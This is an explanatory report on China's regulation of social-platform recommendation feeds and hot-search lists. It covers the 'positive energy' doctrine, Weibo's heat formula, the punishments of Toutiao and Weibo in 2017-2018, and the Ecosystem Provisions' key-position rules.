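# How China regulates recommendation algorithms and hot-search lists on social platforms

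## Feeds, hot-search lists and the bodies that regulate them

China regulates the software that social platforms use to choose and rank what people see. Like many governments, it requires platforms to remove certain content. It also requires platform operators, the companies legally responsible for social, video and news apps, to promote content with "positive energy" (正能量), the official term for uplifting material that supports the Communist Party's values and the social order. This duty covers recommendation algorithms, which select or order content for users, and hot-search lists (热搜), which are public rankings of topics that platforms update throughout the day and that are the same for all users.

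Regulators first punished platforms over their feeds and hot-search lists in 2017 and 2018. Most of the platforms' duties now come from two sets of rules: the Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem (the Ecosystem Provisions), in force since 1 March 2020, and the Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the Algorithm Provisions), in force since 1 March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead internet regulator, handles most of the enforcement.

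Almost everyone online in China uses social networks or watches short videos. *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), a statistical report from the official China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), put the number of internet users at 1.125 billion in December 2025, about 80% of the population. Of these, 1.114 billion used social networks and 1.074 billion watched short videos. Users spent an average of 32.5 hours a week online, and short video gained more hours over the year than any other type of app.

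Weibo, a microblogging service much like X, is smaller than the big video apps but has the best-known hot-search list. It had 561 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026, according to a news report on the company's results (付, 2026, *微博二季度总营收30.8亿元 月活跃用户达5.61亿*).

### Personal feeds and shared lists

Douyin (the Chinese counterpart of TikTok), Toutiao (a news app from the same company, ByteDance) and Xiaohongshu (a lifestyle app known abroad as RedNote) all rely on personalised feeds. The software usually works in stages. It first selects candidate posts from the millions available. For each one, it estimates how likely the user is to watch to the end, like, comment or share, multiplies each probability by a weight set by the company, and adds up the results. It then ranks the posts by their totals, spaces out similar ones and applies the company's own rules. It updates its estimates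 based on what the user does next.

An operator can therefore steer a feed without deleting anything, by keeping a post out of the pool, changing a weight, or adding a rule to the last pass. CNNIC describes such steps in 2025. WeChat's video channel barred vulgar material from its recommendation pool. Kuaishou, Douyin's main rival, used what it calls a positive-energy algorithm to find more "warm" or "useful" posts, and gave users controls to turn individual interests up or down. CNNIC gives no figures for how much these steps changed what people saw.

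Outsiders would struggle to supply such figures because each user sees a different feed. They can record a hot-search list more easily, since it is the same for everyone. Cui and Kertész (2022), in *Competition for popularity and interventions on a Chinese microblogging site*, recorded Weibo's list every five minutes from late May to the end of September 2020. They point out that such a list both shows which topics are popular and makes those topics more popular. Companies, celebrities' agents and officials all have reasons to want to influence what appears on it.

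Douyin and the question-and-answer site Zhihu run their own shared lists beside their feeds. The trade column *推荐算法制造声浪，谁在完成“信息熵减”？* (新立场, 2026) argues that these lists gain value as feeds grow more personal, because a feed that narrows to what a user already likes (an "information cocoon", in the Chinese policy term) leaves the public without a common place to check a story. Its example is the mudslide at Gyirong in Tibet in August 2026. Clips spread quickly through chat groups and video apps without explaining the cause or the casualties, and rumours spread with them. On Weibo's list, 198 related topics covered the disaster from the first scenes to its causes, while rescue agencies posted updates and geologists explained how an ice collapse across the border in Nepal had turned into a debris flow. The column draws on Weibo's own quarterly report and is friendly to the company, and the count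 of 198 does not show how many topics reached the list through public interest alone.

Weibo runs both a recommendation feed and a hot-search list, and the two overlap. Managers told a creators' conference in October 2026 that the feed shows a hot topic first to a narrow audience likely to care, then to neighbouring groups of users, and then to the whole site. 财经网's *2026微博V影响力大会* (2026), a business site's report of the event, gives the company's figures. In the third quarter of 2026, the feed's hot topics had 21% more users than a year earlier, and use of Weibo's separate topic lists, which sit beside the main one, had grown by 93%.

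### How a topic reaches Weibo's list

Weibo launched a real-time list in 2014 and refreshed it every ten minutes. In 2017 it moved to every minute. The main list has 50 numbered places, and users have long suspected the company of selling them. In August 2021 Weibo answered with a public statement that the top 50 reflects users' real behaviour, as Zhang (2021), in *Weibo Denies Top 50 List Is Commercially Manipulated*, reported. It also published a formula, which Cui and Kertész reproduce:

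H = (S + D + R) × I

H is the "heat" of a topic at a given moment. The other letters stand for four signals:

- S, search: the number of searches, counting both typed searches and clicks that jump to a search.
- D, discussion: the number of original posts and reposts.
- R, reading: the number of times users read posts on the topic.
- I, interaction: the interaction rate on the topic's results page, the page that a search for it opens.

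Because the interaction term, I, multiplies everything else, a topic that people look up and then ignore scores poorly. Buying fake searches would therefore achieve little unless the buyer also faked the interaction. The search part of the formula probably counts taps on the list as clicks that jump to a search. If so, a high place on the list brings a topic more clicks, which help keep it high.

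The formula also has no weights, although reads normally far outnumber searches and would dominate a plain sum. It has no time window or term for fake activity either, so Weibo must be doing some processing that the formula leaves out. The company may have changed its method since 2021. CNNIC reports that in 2025 Weibo was publishing its rules for entry to the list and for the data behind it, and that it had added labels showing what was driving a topic's heat.

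Some lines on the screen bypass the formula. Until 2021 advertisers could occupy one or two of the 50 ranks, and in 2020 the paid topics carried a small label meaning "recommended". Since 2021 Weibo has placed paid topics, without a number, between ranks 3 and 4 and between ranks 6 and 7, so the list can run to 52 lines. Another line appears above rank 1, which Cui and Kertész describe as a positive-energy recommendation slot that Weibo often uses to promote positive content.

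Staff can also change the rankings through manual intervention, which means pinning, promoting, demoting or removing items that an algorithm has ranked. One sign of this is that new topics on Weibo followed working hours in 2020. The platform added almost none between midnight and 7 a.m., a sharper drop than users' sleeping habits would produce.

An invented example puts these layers together. Five topics compete for the list, with volumes in thousands.

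| Topic | S | D | R | I | Score | Order by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor's divorce | 400 | 150 | 450 | 0.90 | 900 | 1 |
| Typhoon landfall | 300 | 100 | 600 | 0.70 | 700 | 2 |
| Cup final | 250 | 150 | 400 | 0.75 | 600 | 3 |
| Factory fire | 200 | 100 | 300 | 0.80 | 480 | 4 |
| Village teacher | 300 | 50 | 550 | 0.40 | 360 | 5 |

The village teacher has more searches and reads than the cup final, but few people interact with the story and it comes last. Now the operator makes three changes. It pins the village teacher above the list as the positive-energy item. It sells the slot after rank 3 to a phone maker. And it halves the score of the actor's divorce, from 900 to 450, which drops the topic just below the factory fire. Users see this:

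| Line on screen | Number shown | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (pinned) | Village teacher |
| 2 | 1 | Typhoon landfall |
| 3 | 2 | Cup final |
| 4 | 3 | Factory fire |
| 5 | none (paid) | Phone launch |
| 6 | 4 | Actor's divorce |

The topic with the highest score has dropped from the first line to the sixth. A careful user can spot the pin and the advertisement because neither has a number, but nothing on the screen shows the demotion. The factory fire has also climbed a rank although nobody adjusted its position, so a topic can rise on the list without interest in it having grown.

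Weibo has an obvious commercial interest in selling places on its hot-search list. 付 reports that advertising brought in $381 million of its $453.8 million revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or 84%, though that total covers all of Weibo's advertising. Critics worry about more than the openly marked slots. 吴 and 王 (2025), in *从公共镜像到算法商品*, a Chinese journal article on hot lists as traded goods, also describe an underground trade in rankings. They want paid places to carry clear labels and prices, and they propose that the state license the lists. They fear that consumers are being deceived, but they also argue that lists controlled by money undermine the principle that the Party manages the media, so they object to who steers the lists rather than to steering itself.

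### The Cyberspace Administration and its partners

Several agencies would have an interest in the invented list. The pinned teacher and the demoted divorce concern the CAC, which supervises online content. The phone launch concerns the State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces advertising and competition law and can act against disguised advertisements. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, might open a case if somebody had hired thousands of fake accounts to push the cup final up the list. The police can also detain people for spreading rumours. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology licenses internet services and supervises the telecoms carriers that connect them to users. These four agencies jointly issued the Algorithm Provisions. A separate broadcasting regulator has some authority over video and entertainment programmes.

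The CAC leads because it is both a government regulator and a Party office, with a separate name for each role. Its state name is the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室). The State Council, China's cabinet, set it up in 2011 and gave it authority over online content nationwide in 2014. Under its Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (中央网络安全和信息化委员会办公室), it serves a Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Both offices have the same staff and website, and since 2018 the official lists of institutions have placed the CAC among the organs of the Party's Central Committee.

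The footnotes to CNNIC's report cite the same website under both the Party name and the state name. They use the Party name for three 2025 documents on enforcement against the misuse of AI, false information from independent accounts, and the stirring up of negative emotion, and the state name for a register of generative AI services. This follows the usual division of work, which has some exceptions, in which the Party office runs the campaigns and the state agency issues formal rules and keeps the registers.

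Both names have practical effects. A ministry normally has to bargain with other ministries of the same rank, whereas the CAC acts for a commission whose leaders outrank ministers. A company can in principle challenge a state agency's decision in court under the Administrative Litigation Law, but the law does not allow suits against a Party organ. Provincial cyberspace offices do much of the daily work. Beijing's office deals with Weibo, Douyin and Toutiao, and Shanghai's with Xiaohongshu.

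### Ranks of rules and the ladder of sanctions

The documents that these bodies issue differ in legal force, and the rank of a document limits the penalties that it can create.

| Rank | Who issues it | Example | Penalties it can create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017 | All kinds, including detention |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Measures on internet information services, 2000 | All kinds except detention |
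| Departmental rule | The CAC or ministries, often jointly | Ecosystem Provisions, Algorithm Provisions | Warnings, published criticism, limited fines |
| Campaign notice | The CAC, usually under its Party name | Clear and Bright campaigns (清朗) | None of its own |

Most of the detailed duties on feeds and lists are in the lower half of this table. The State Council said in 2021 that fines set by a departmental rule on its own authority should normally not exceed 100,000 yuan (roughly $15,000), or 200,000 yuan in some matters of health and financial safety. Weibo took in 100,000 yuan of revenue every four minutes or slightly more in the second quarter of 2026. For heavier penalties, a departmental rule has to rely on those in a law or administrative regulation.

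A campaign notice has even less formal legal force. Each Clear and Bright campaign is a time-limited enforcement drive against a named problem, and any penalties must come from existing rules. But a notice can list the exact types of topic that officials want off the hot-search lists at the time, which no statute does, so operators have good reason to read it closely.

The rules also sort content into categories, which affects rankings. Illegal information is content that platforms must stop transmitting, remove and report. Harmful information (不良信息) is lawful but disapproved content, such as hyped celebrity scandal, that platforms must prevent and resist. The regulator mainly controls where this second kind of content ranks. In the invented list, the actor's divorce could well fall under harmful information. Users may then go on posting about it, but the operator comes under pressure to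 keep it out of key positions, the prominent places named in the rules, such as front pages, hot-search lists, topic lists and pop-up windows.

When officials find fault, they often begin with a regulatory summons (约谈), a formal meeting at which they tell the company to correct its conduct. Chinese law does not count the summons as a penalty, so the company gets no penalty hearing and has little to appeal against, but the CAC often publicises it. Officials can go further by ordering corrections by a deadline, issuing a warning or published criticism, or imposing a fine, which under some laws can also apply to the managers responsible. A more severe step is to stop part of the service by freezing a list or a channel, blocking new registrations, or having app stores remove the app. The most severe measures are closing the service and withdrawing its licence.

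Officials can skip milder measures or use several at once, and a suspension usually hurts a large platform more than a fine under a departmental rule. In June 2020 the cyberspace authority made Weibo stop updating its hot-search list for a week, saying the company had interfered with online communication. Cui and Kertész were recording the list at the time, so their data have a week-long gap.

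## 2012 to 2018: "Positive energy" becomes policy and the first platforms are punished

In December 2017, regulators suspended parts of Toutiao for a day. A month later they froze Weibo's hot-search list for the first time (the second freeze came in June 2020), and less than three months after that they permanently closed a joke app from the company behind Toutiao. Each time, they accused the operator of spreading vulgar content and expected it to show more "positive energy", a phrase that had been internet slang only a few years earlier.

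### From a torch relay to a Party slogan

Accounts of the phrase usually begin with the British psychologist Richard Wiseman. In his self-help book *Rip It Up*, Wiseman argues that people can make themselves happy by acting happy, for example by smiling and moving confidently. The Chinese edition came out in August 2012 under the title 正能量, "positive energy", but Hird points out in *Smile Yourself Happy* (2017) that the English text does not contain the term.

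The book probably did not start the fashion, and its Chinese publisher may have chosen a title that was already popular. The World of Chinese's *Good Vibes* (2020) describes how the phrase took off online during the torch relay for the London Olympics, which ended in July 2012, before the Chinese edition appeared. The organisers had picked some ordinary Chinese citizens as torchbearers, including a kebab seller who had raised more than 100,000 yuan for some 200 poor students by selling mutton skewers. Weibo users cheered the torchbearers on with slogans about igniting positive energy and detonating a "small universe", an image that Hird traces to the Japanese cartoon *Saint Seiya*.

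Officials took up the phrase within weeks. Triggs, in *The Ideological Function of "Positive Energy" Discourse*, dates its first appearance in headlines in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, to August 2012. Xi Jinping became the Party's general secretary that November, and in December he called for more positive energy in relations with the United States. In January 2013 the head of Beijing's propaganda office told the city's 2.06 million propaganda workers to promote it in their online posts. That is about a tenth of Beijing's population, so the figure must include many people who did such work alongside other jobs. Hird cites a report that some bloggers were "bemused and angry".

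Over the next two years the phrase became a standing request to people who publish online. In February 2014 Xi said he wanted cyberspace to become "clear and bright", the words that the CAC later used to name its campaigns. In October 2014, by Hird's account, he asked online authors to put more positive energy into their writing. He told a forum of artists that their works should be like sunshine and a spring breeze, according to China Media Project's *Positive Energy*, a dictionary entry from a research group that tracks the Party's language. (The entry places the forum in 2013, a year too early.)

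At a meeting with British officials and companies in September 2013, Lu Wei, who then ran the national internet regulator, credited Wiseman with the phrase and added that it had "acquired extra levels of meaning in China today". China Media Project connects these meanings with two older terms: "emphasising positive news", a favourite under Xi's two predecessors, and "guidance of public opinion", the principle that the press must lead the public towards the Party's view, which has been central to Party media policy since June 1989. Editors had therefore long been expected to favour good news, but the new wording extended that demand to people who had never worked for a newspaper and, in time, to companies that employed few editors.

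State media were using the phrase "positive energy" heavily by the time regulators punished the first platforms. The Philosophy for Life blog post *How the CCP took its 'positive energy' ideology* cites a database count of 5,318 mentions in major state media in 2017 and 4,427 in 2018.

### What counts as positive energy

Triggs gives the most detailed account of how official media used "positive energy". She searched *People's Daily Online*, the paper's website, and found 9,842 articles from 2012 to the end of 2016 that contained the term. She then narrowed the search to headlines and removed duplicates and a few articles about clean energy. She sorted the remaining 540 articles into ten themes.

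The largest groups of articles were about morality and government reform, followed by international relations and the management of the media. Articles on morality mostly praised private acts, such as people queuing to give blood after an accident or a boy collecting scrap to pay his father's medical bill. Articles on reform spoke of "anti-corruption positive energy". Those on the media called for stricter supervision to make the internet cleaner, and one reminded readers that freedom of speech has limits. Triggs coded everything herself and warns that this leaves room for error, so the exact sizes of the groups matter less than their range.

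People outside the official press used the term even more broadly. Hird found a Chinese LGBT group that described the growing number of gay films as positive energy, a Buddhist monk who taught students and entrepreneurs to produce it through meditation, and a management writer who wanted companies to cultivate it in their staff. In 2013, advertisements on Beijing subway handgrips advised tired commuters to put on a smile before leaving home, whatever the state of their work or money.

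Scholars disagree about what the state gains from promoting "positive energy". Hird argues that the cheerful advice makes people responsible for their own unhappiness and draws attention away from its economic causes. In the commentaries Triggs studies, newspapers discuss corruption and moral decline at length and ask citizens to help the government put things right, so she thinks the aim is to win agreement with Party rule rather than to avoid mentioning problems. Chen and Wang (2019), in *The Discipline of Happiness*, argue that the language leads people to treat the state's interests as their own good. None of the three studies measures whether readers were persuaded. Hird and Triggs could both be right about their own material, because subway posters and newspaper commentaries may serve different purposes.

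Yang and Tang (2018), in *"Positive energy"*, attribute the term's relative success to its "semantic versatility". People already used the phrase for kindness and encouragement, so officials could use it for loyalty as well. The two uses reinforced each other, and anyone who objects to propaganda with this label appears to object to kindness.

The same looseness makes the duty to spread positive energy hard for platform operators to apply. Staff can check a picture for pornography, but they have no similar test for positive energy. Footage of firefighters carrying people out of a burning factory would easily qualify, while a post asking who had locked the exits during the same fire might count as negative. An operator that cannot predict how an official will judge a topic can safely promote what state media and government accounts have already published. The vagueness also helps the regulator,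 who can find fault with a front page even when every item on it is lawful.

### The *People's Daily* attacks Toutiao

Toutiao was an obvious target. By 2017 it had 120 million daily users and a valuation of about $20 billion, and its feed depended on software that learned from readers' clicks. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* in late 2016 that Toutiao was not a media company and should not impose values on its readers. In *Arguing with Robots*, Laskai reports one user saying that the app's biggest attraction was that it filtered out the "brainwashing media", meaning state media.

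The *People's Daily* published a first attack on news algorithms on 6 July 2017, headlined "News Must Not Be Hijacked By Algorithms". China Media Project, which translated it, reports that many readers thought it was aimed at Toutiao. The writer, Lu Hong, granted that algorithms save readers time and make journalists think about their audience, but complained that apps flooded the screen with similar items after a single click. He wrote that people open a horrific story out of instinct, which is not intelligence. Much of the piece was advice to traditional newspapers, which he urged to use the technology without becoming its slaves.

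*People's Daily Online* followed with three commentaries on consecutive days from 18 September. The first, signed Yu Sheng, probably a pseudonym, named Toutiao and said that clickbait and pictures of scantily dressed models had become an "intractable disease" of the app. It blamed the algorithm for judging items only by whether they would catch attention and bring in users. The second commentary warned of the information cocoon, and the third said that algorithms could become the opposite of innovation.

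The charge of vulgarity is plausible, because a feed that gives heavy weight to clicks can promote suggestive pictures without anyone at the company intending it. When readers click on one, the software shows similar pictures to more people. But Yu Sheng did not show how much of Toutiao's feed consisted of such material, or that editors competing for the same advertising would have chosen less of it.

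China Media Project suspects there was also a worry that readers could use the apps to avoid messages the authorities wanted them to absorb. The remark by Laskai's acquaintance fits this reading. The *People's Daily* also had a commercial stake, since apps like Toutiao were taking readers from newspapers. The *Beijing Times* had closed at the end of 2016, and Shanghai's *Oriental Morning Post* on the first day of 2017.

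Yu Sheng proposed human editors as the remedy. In the long run he hoped for 人机结合, which Laskai takes to mean a future merging of human and machine minds. The phrase can also simply mean a combination of staff and software, which the company went on to build.

Toutiao was conciliatory. In the same month it held a forum on using AI against false news and showed a new "anti-rumour database" to officials from the Party's propaganda department, the CAC and the press and broadcasting regulator. The database was said to identify rumours with 80% accuracy, but nobody could tell from that figure whether it worked well without knowing how many true stories it flagged by mistake. Laskai thinks the executives mainly wanted to show that their algorithms could also serve the state. In January 2018 one of the company's engineers, Cao Huanhuan, gave a public talk on how the recommendation system worked,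 including its filters for vulgar content.

By then officials had moved from criticism to punishment. On 29 December 2017 Beijing's cyberspace office accused Toutiao and a rival, Phoenix News, of spreading vulgar information and running news services without proper permission. Toutiao had to stop updating six channels, including its main recommended feed, for 24 hours. Within days it replaced its "Society" channel, which covered crime and gossip, with one called "New Era", after Xi's name for his own period in office. It also advertised for 2,000 content reviewers and said it would prefer Party members.

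### Weibo's list disappears for a week

Four weeks later, on 27 January 2018, Beijing's cyberspace office summoned Weibo's managers under the CAC's direction. It said Weibo had failed in its duty to check what users posted and had kept spreading content that was vulgar or pornographic, discriminated against ethnic groups, or led public opinion in the wrong direction.

Weibo then announced that from 9 p.m. that day until 9 p.m. on 3 February it would take offline the hot-search list, the separate list of hot topics, a question-and-answer service, and sections for posts on celebrities and relationships. Formally, the company was correcting itself after a conversation, and it was not fined. In *Why Weibo and Chinese Celebrities Are Put into the Naughty Corner*, Koetse describes the empty space that users found in the sidebar that week. She thinks ordinary users bore the brunt of a punishment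 meant for the company and its stars.

Along with its self-criticism, Weibo named celebrities who had allegedly bought their way to the top of the list. Its accusations are weak evidence against any one of them, because Weibo was under pressure to show that it was acting, only it had the data on fake searches, and the public could not check its findings. Naming the celebrities also drew attention away from Weibo and toward them.

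The regulator had summoned Weibo over the content of its list, not over the buying of places on it. A topic the regulator considered vulgar could reach first place through millions of genuine searches, and in an honest ranking this would have happened quite often. To satisfy the regulator, Weibo had to change the list itself as well as keep out fake traffic.

When the features came back on 3 February, Weibo had added a "New Era" section for positive-energy content at the top of the list. From then on, the most visible place on the list no longer depended on what users searched for. The pinned line that Cui and Kertész recorded above rank 1 in 2020 served the same purpose. Weibo also promised that staff would monitor the rankings around the clock.

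### The end of Neihan Duanzi

In spring 2018 the pressure spread to video and humour apps. State television criticised Kuaishou for videos that showed teenage mothers, and at the start of April the company's chief executive, Su Hua, published an apology. He wrote that an algorithm's values are those of the people behind it. Kuaishou said it would hire 3,000 more reviewers, bringing the total to 5,000.

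On 9 April regulators had app stores remove four news apps: Toutiao for three weeks, Phoenix News for two weeks, NetEase News for one week and Tencent's Tiantian Kuaibao for three days. People who had already installed the apps could keep using them, so the removals mainly kept the apps from gaining new users.

The next day the national broadcasting regulator ordered Toutiao's company, ByteDance, to close Neihan Duanzi (roughly "jokes with a hidden meaning") permanently. Users of the app posted short videos and jokes, many of them crude. Its tens of millions of followers thought of themselves as a club, and some recognised each other on the road by one long honk and two short ones. The regulator said the app was vulgar and badly oriented and had caused strong resentment among internet users. It did not publish a list of the offending posts. Some observers suspected that officials disliked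 the fans' habit of organising offline, but the regulator cited only the content.

Zhang Yiming published his apology on 11 April, a date also given in *#PositiveEnergy Douyin* by Chen, Valdovinos Kaye and Zeng. He said that the product had taken the wrong path and carried content that conflicted with socialist core values, the Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. He wrote that the company had relied too much on technology and had not understood that those values must guide it. He promised to strengthen the role of the chief editor, give more distribution to official media, and expand the content operations and review team from 6,000 to 10,000 people.

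Sixteen months earlier, Zhang had said that his company should not impose values on its readers. It is unclear from the letter whether he had changed his mind, because he wrote it within a day of losing one app and while another was out of the app stores. His practical promises are more informative. He promised a larger review team, which would do ordinary moderation and catch more posts after users had uploaded them. He also promised extra distribution for official media, which would change the ranking itself, even for posts that broke no rule.

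Chen and colleagues studied how this worked on Douyin, the company's video app, by going through its functions step by step and analysing more than 800 videos from a separate trending section called Positive Energy. By June 2018, over 500 government accounts had promoted positive energy on Douyin, and their videos had been viewed more than 1.6 billion times, or about three million times per account. The researchers describe the style as "playful patriotism", in which short, entertaining clips carry the state's message. It is unclear how much of this viewing came from users' taste and how much from the company's promotion. But the total shows that an app built around personalised feeds could give official content a very large audience, which Yu Sheng's commentary had given readers little reason to expect.

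### Xi's instruction of January 2019

Until then regulators had acted company by company, mostly after problems had occurred. They punished operators for their feeds and lists without setting out in general terms what a correct one would contain. ByteDance, Kuaishou and Weibo each offered their own corrections, and smaller companies could only copy these and hope they would satisfy regulators.

On 25 January 2019 Xi took the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, to the offices of the *People's Daily* for a study session on the media. In the text that the Party journal *Qiushi* published in March, he called for the use of AI in gathering, producing and distributing news. He said that "mainstream value orientation" (主流价值导向), meaning agreement with officially endorsed values, should steer algorithms to improve the guidance of public opinion. He also said that traditional and new media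 should face the same standard and that the state should manage new media according to law.

Party theorists read the speech's line on algorithms as covering far more than state media's own apps, although much of the speech was about helping those media to modernise. Wan Xinrong (2024), in *用主流价值导向驾驭算法的内在动因、本质透视与实践路径*, an article in a leading Marxist journal, treats the line as a programme for recommendation software in general. Wan argues that an algorithm is never neutral, because people choose its training data and its goals, and a company chooses goals that make money. In Wan's account, personalised feeds then narrow what each user sees, and platforms take over the power to set the public agenda that official media once held. Wan concludes that the Party should claim the power to decide the direction of algorithms' development, to manage the services that use them, and to shape what people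 say through them.

Su Hua had said much the same about values in 2018, and many Western critics of social media would accept that first step, but it does not settle whose values should replace the company's. Wan chooses socialist core values on the assumption that they represent the whole people, which a critic would dispute. Wan also does not measure how far feeds have weakened support for those values. The article is more useful as a guide to what steering means in practice. Wan wants platforms to give uplifting content more weight in recommendations, promote it through pop-up windows and pinned positions, and let staff override software that can process a post's labels but not its meaning.

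Theorists also treat this as a security matter. Jiang Junming (2024), in *推荐算法影响下主流意识形态传播的挑战及应对策略*, quotes Xi as saying that the internet is the front line of the ideological struggle and that whoever holds the leading role there protects the country's sovereignty and political power. On this view, a celebrity scandal at the top of a hot-search list is in bad taste and also occupies a position the Party needs.

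The 2018 cases had already supplied most of the methods: a reserved place at the top, extra distribution for official media, and large teams of reviewers. With Xi's line, regulators had a general principle for requiring these of every operator before anything had gone wrong. Before the end of 2019, the CAC had written "mainstream value orientation" into the Ecosystem Provisions. The shared wording makes a connection to the speech very likely, but drafting records are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the text it prompted. Nine agencies issued joint goals for governing algorithms in 2021, translated in DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021), and the Algorithm Provisions followed in 2022.

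## 2019 to 2020: Content rules for front pages and hot-search lists

The CAC issued general rules, the Ecosystem Provisions, within a year of Xi's visit to the *People's Daily*. It published a draft on 10 September 2019, took comments for a month and released the final text on 20 December. The rules took effect in March 2020 and apply to platforms and to anyone who posts online. The CAC sorts content into encouraged, illegal and harmful, and a platform's duties depend on a post's class and where in the app it appears.

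### Encouraged, illegal and harmful content

Article 5 of the Ecosystem Provisions lists seven kinds of content that the CAC encourages people to produce. Two are openly political: posts that promote Xi Jinping Thought, the leader's official doctrine, and those that publicise the Party's policies and major decisions. Four others cover economic and social achievements, socialist core values, answers to public concerns that help people reach a consensus, and content that improves China's image abroad. The last is a catch-all for tasteful, responsible content that praises truth, goodness and beauty or promotes unity and stability.

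An unnamed CAC official said in December 2019 that the rules clarified the "concrete scope" of positive energy, according to China Media Project's *Mass Line Content Control* (2020). That makes Article 5 the closest thing to a legal definition of the phrase. Operators can easily tell that it covers a report on a Party congress, but its catch-all item could also cover almost any cheerful video. In the Japanese-language, article-by-article commentary *ネットワーク情報コンテンツ環境ガバナンス規定*, Wu Jinchao (2021) thinks the item on China's influence abroad is closer to a slogan than to a legal rule, because ordinary Chinese users can post only on domestic networks.

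Article 6 bans eleven kinds of illegal information, including content that opposes the basic principles of the constitution, endangers national security, harms the state's honour, stirs up ethnic hatred, spreads pornography or defames somebody. Much of this repeats older law. The State Council's rules of 2000, translated in China Daily's *Administration of Internet Information Services Procedures*, also begin their list of banned content with opposition to the constitution's basic principles. Wu found that one item, distorting or mocking the deeds of heroes and martyrs, was in neither those rules nor the Cybersecurity Law. The legislature had protected heroes and martyrs with a separate law in 2018.

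Article 7 lists nine kinds of harmful information, several of which are milder versions of illegal content. They include sexual teasing (pornography is illegal), inciting prejudice against people from a particular region (inciting ethnic hatred is illegal), and "improper" comment on disasters such as floods (rumours about them can be illegal if they disrupt social order). The list also covers headlines that badly misrepresent the story, the hyping of affairs and scandals, gory pictures, vulgarity, and material that could lead children to copy dangerous behaviour. It ends with anything else that has a bad effect on the online "ecosystem". Wu objects that people will interpret this last category differently, and notes that the restrictions cover subjects, such as disasters, that tend to provoke criticism of the government.

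Hao (2024), in *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents*, translates the Chinese term for this class, 不良信息, as "adverse" information, while the law firm Harris Sliwoski uses "negative." The firm also points out that people who post, like platforms, need only "prevent and resist" such information.

Some early press coverage missed this. Pulse Ghana's *China introduced a sweeping new law*, a reprint from Business Insider, opened by announcing a ban on "all negative content online". It also warned, with better reason, that officials could use the law's conditions to suppress news of the coronavirus, which was then spreading. China Law Translate, a translation project, had called the conditions "distressingly vague and easily abused".

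Most posts fall into none of the three classes. A photograph of someone's lunch, for example, neither promotes the Party's policies nor hypes a scandal, so a platform may carry it and feature it on its front page.

### The key positions

Article 11 names the places where the class of a post matters most. The CAC sorted them by type of service.

| Service | Key positions |
|---|---|
| News | First screen of the front page, pop-up windows, pages for important news |
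| Public accounts (channels that people and organisations run inside apps such as WeChat) | Selected items, hot searches |
| Blogs and microblogs | Popular recommendations, ranking lists, pop-up windows, location-based sections |
| Search engines | Hot search terms and images, default searches |
| Forums | First screen, ranking lists, pop-up windows |
| Audio and video | First screen, "discover" and selected sections, ranking lists, pop-up windows |
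| Browsers, site directories and keyboard software | First screen, ranking lists, skins, suggested words, pop-up windows |
| E-books, games and animation | First screen, selected items, ranking lists, pop-up windows |
| Local services and knowledge platforms | First screen, popular recommendations, pop-up windows |
| Online shops | First screen, recommendation areas |
| App stores and pre-installed apps | First screen, recommendation areas |
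| Services for minors | Columns, sections and products made for them |
| Any other service | Prominent places likely to attract users' attention |

Weibo's hot-search list is a ranking list on a microblog. Douyin opens on a recommended video, so the "first screen" of a video service arguably includes the start of every user's personal feed. Under the last row, officials can treat a new feature as a key position without amending the rules.

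In the first paragraph of Article 11, the CAC "encourages" (鼓励) platforms to keep to the mainstream value orientation and "actively present" Article 5 content in these places. In the second, it says platforms "must not" (不得) show harmful information there. In 2020, platforms therefore had a legal duty to keep harmful information such as celebrity scandal off their hot-search lists, but no equally clear duty to feature Article 5 content such as stories about model workers.

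The same distinction appears in the other articles on platforms. The usual word for a duty is 应当, which is binding in Chinese legislation whether English versions translate it as "shall" or "should".

| Article | What it covers | Force | Penalty clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Fostering a positive and healthy online culture | Duty | None specific |
| 10 | Blocking illegal information; preventing and resisting harmful information | Ban and duty | Article 35 |
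| 11, first paragraph | Showing encouraged content in key positions | Encouragement | None |
| 11, second paragraph | Keeping harmful information out of key positions | Ban | Article 36 |
| 12 | Designing personalised recommendation to fit Articles 10 and 11 | Duty | Article 37 |
| 22 | Not interfering with how information appears in order to harm others' rights or make illegal gains | Ban | Article 38 |

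Platforms must also appoint a manager responsible for content, monitor their pages in real time, check advertisements, publish their own rules, handle complaints and write an annual report. Wu infers that the report is meant for the cyberspace offices, because Article 33 requires them to assess each platform regularly.

The rules also cover harmful posts outside the key positions. Article 10 requires a platform that finds illegal or harmful information to immediately take "disposal measures" in accordance with the law, keep records and report it to the authorities. The CAC did not specify which measures platforms should use for harmful posts. Article 34 lists warnings, restricted functions and account closures, but only for people who publish illegal information. A platform could plausibly comply with Article 10 by limiting how far a harmful post spreads, but deleting it would be less risky.

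Article 12 requires platforms with personalised feeds to build a recommendation model that meets the requirements of Articles 10 and 11, let staff intervene manually and give users some choice. But half of Article 11 is only an encouragement. Read literally, it requires platforms to keep harmful posts out of the feed's prominent places but leaves extra exposure for positive energy voluntary. A regulator could still argue that a model that ignores the mainstream value orientation does not meet Article 11, and then punish the platform under Article 37. The later Algorithm Provisions removed the doubt by replacing the CAC's encouragement with a requirement, translated as "shall" in ETO AGORA's English version, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*.

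Operators probably never felt very free to ignore the encouragement. Weibo had added its "New Era" section in 2018 after regulators summoned the company, before any general rule on key positions existed.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

China Media Project compared the September draft with the final version and found "little substantive change". The draft already listed the seven encouraged kinds of content, as a summary by Chinascope shows. Most of the changes made the rules milder.

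The draft banned users from posting anything on either the illegal or the harmful list, according to the law firm bulletin CMS Law-Now's *China issues opinions to regulate educational application programs* (2019). The final rules' duty to "prevent and resist" harmful information is looser. The draft's harmful list also included extravagant lifestyles and flaunting wealth, according to South China Morning Post's *China's internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote 'mainstream values'*. The final Article 7 mentions neither, although an official could still classify a video showing off sports cars as "vulgar" content or apply the catch-all.

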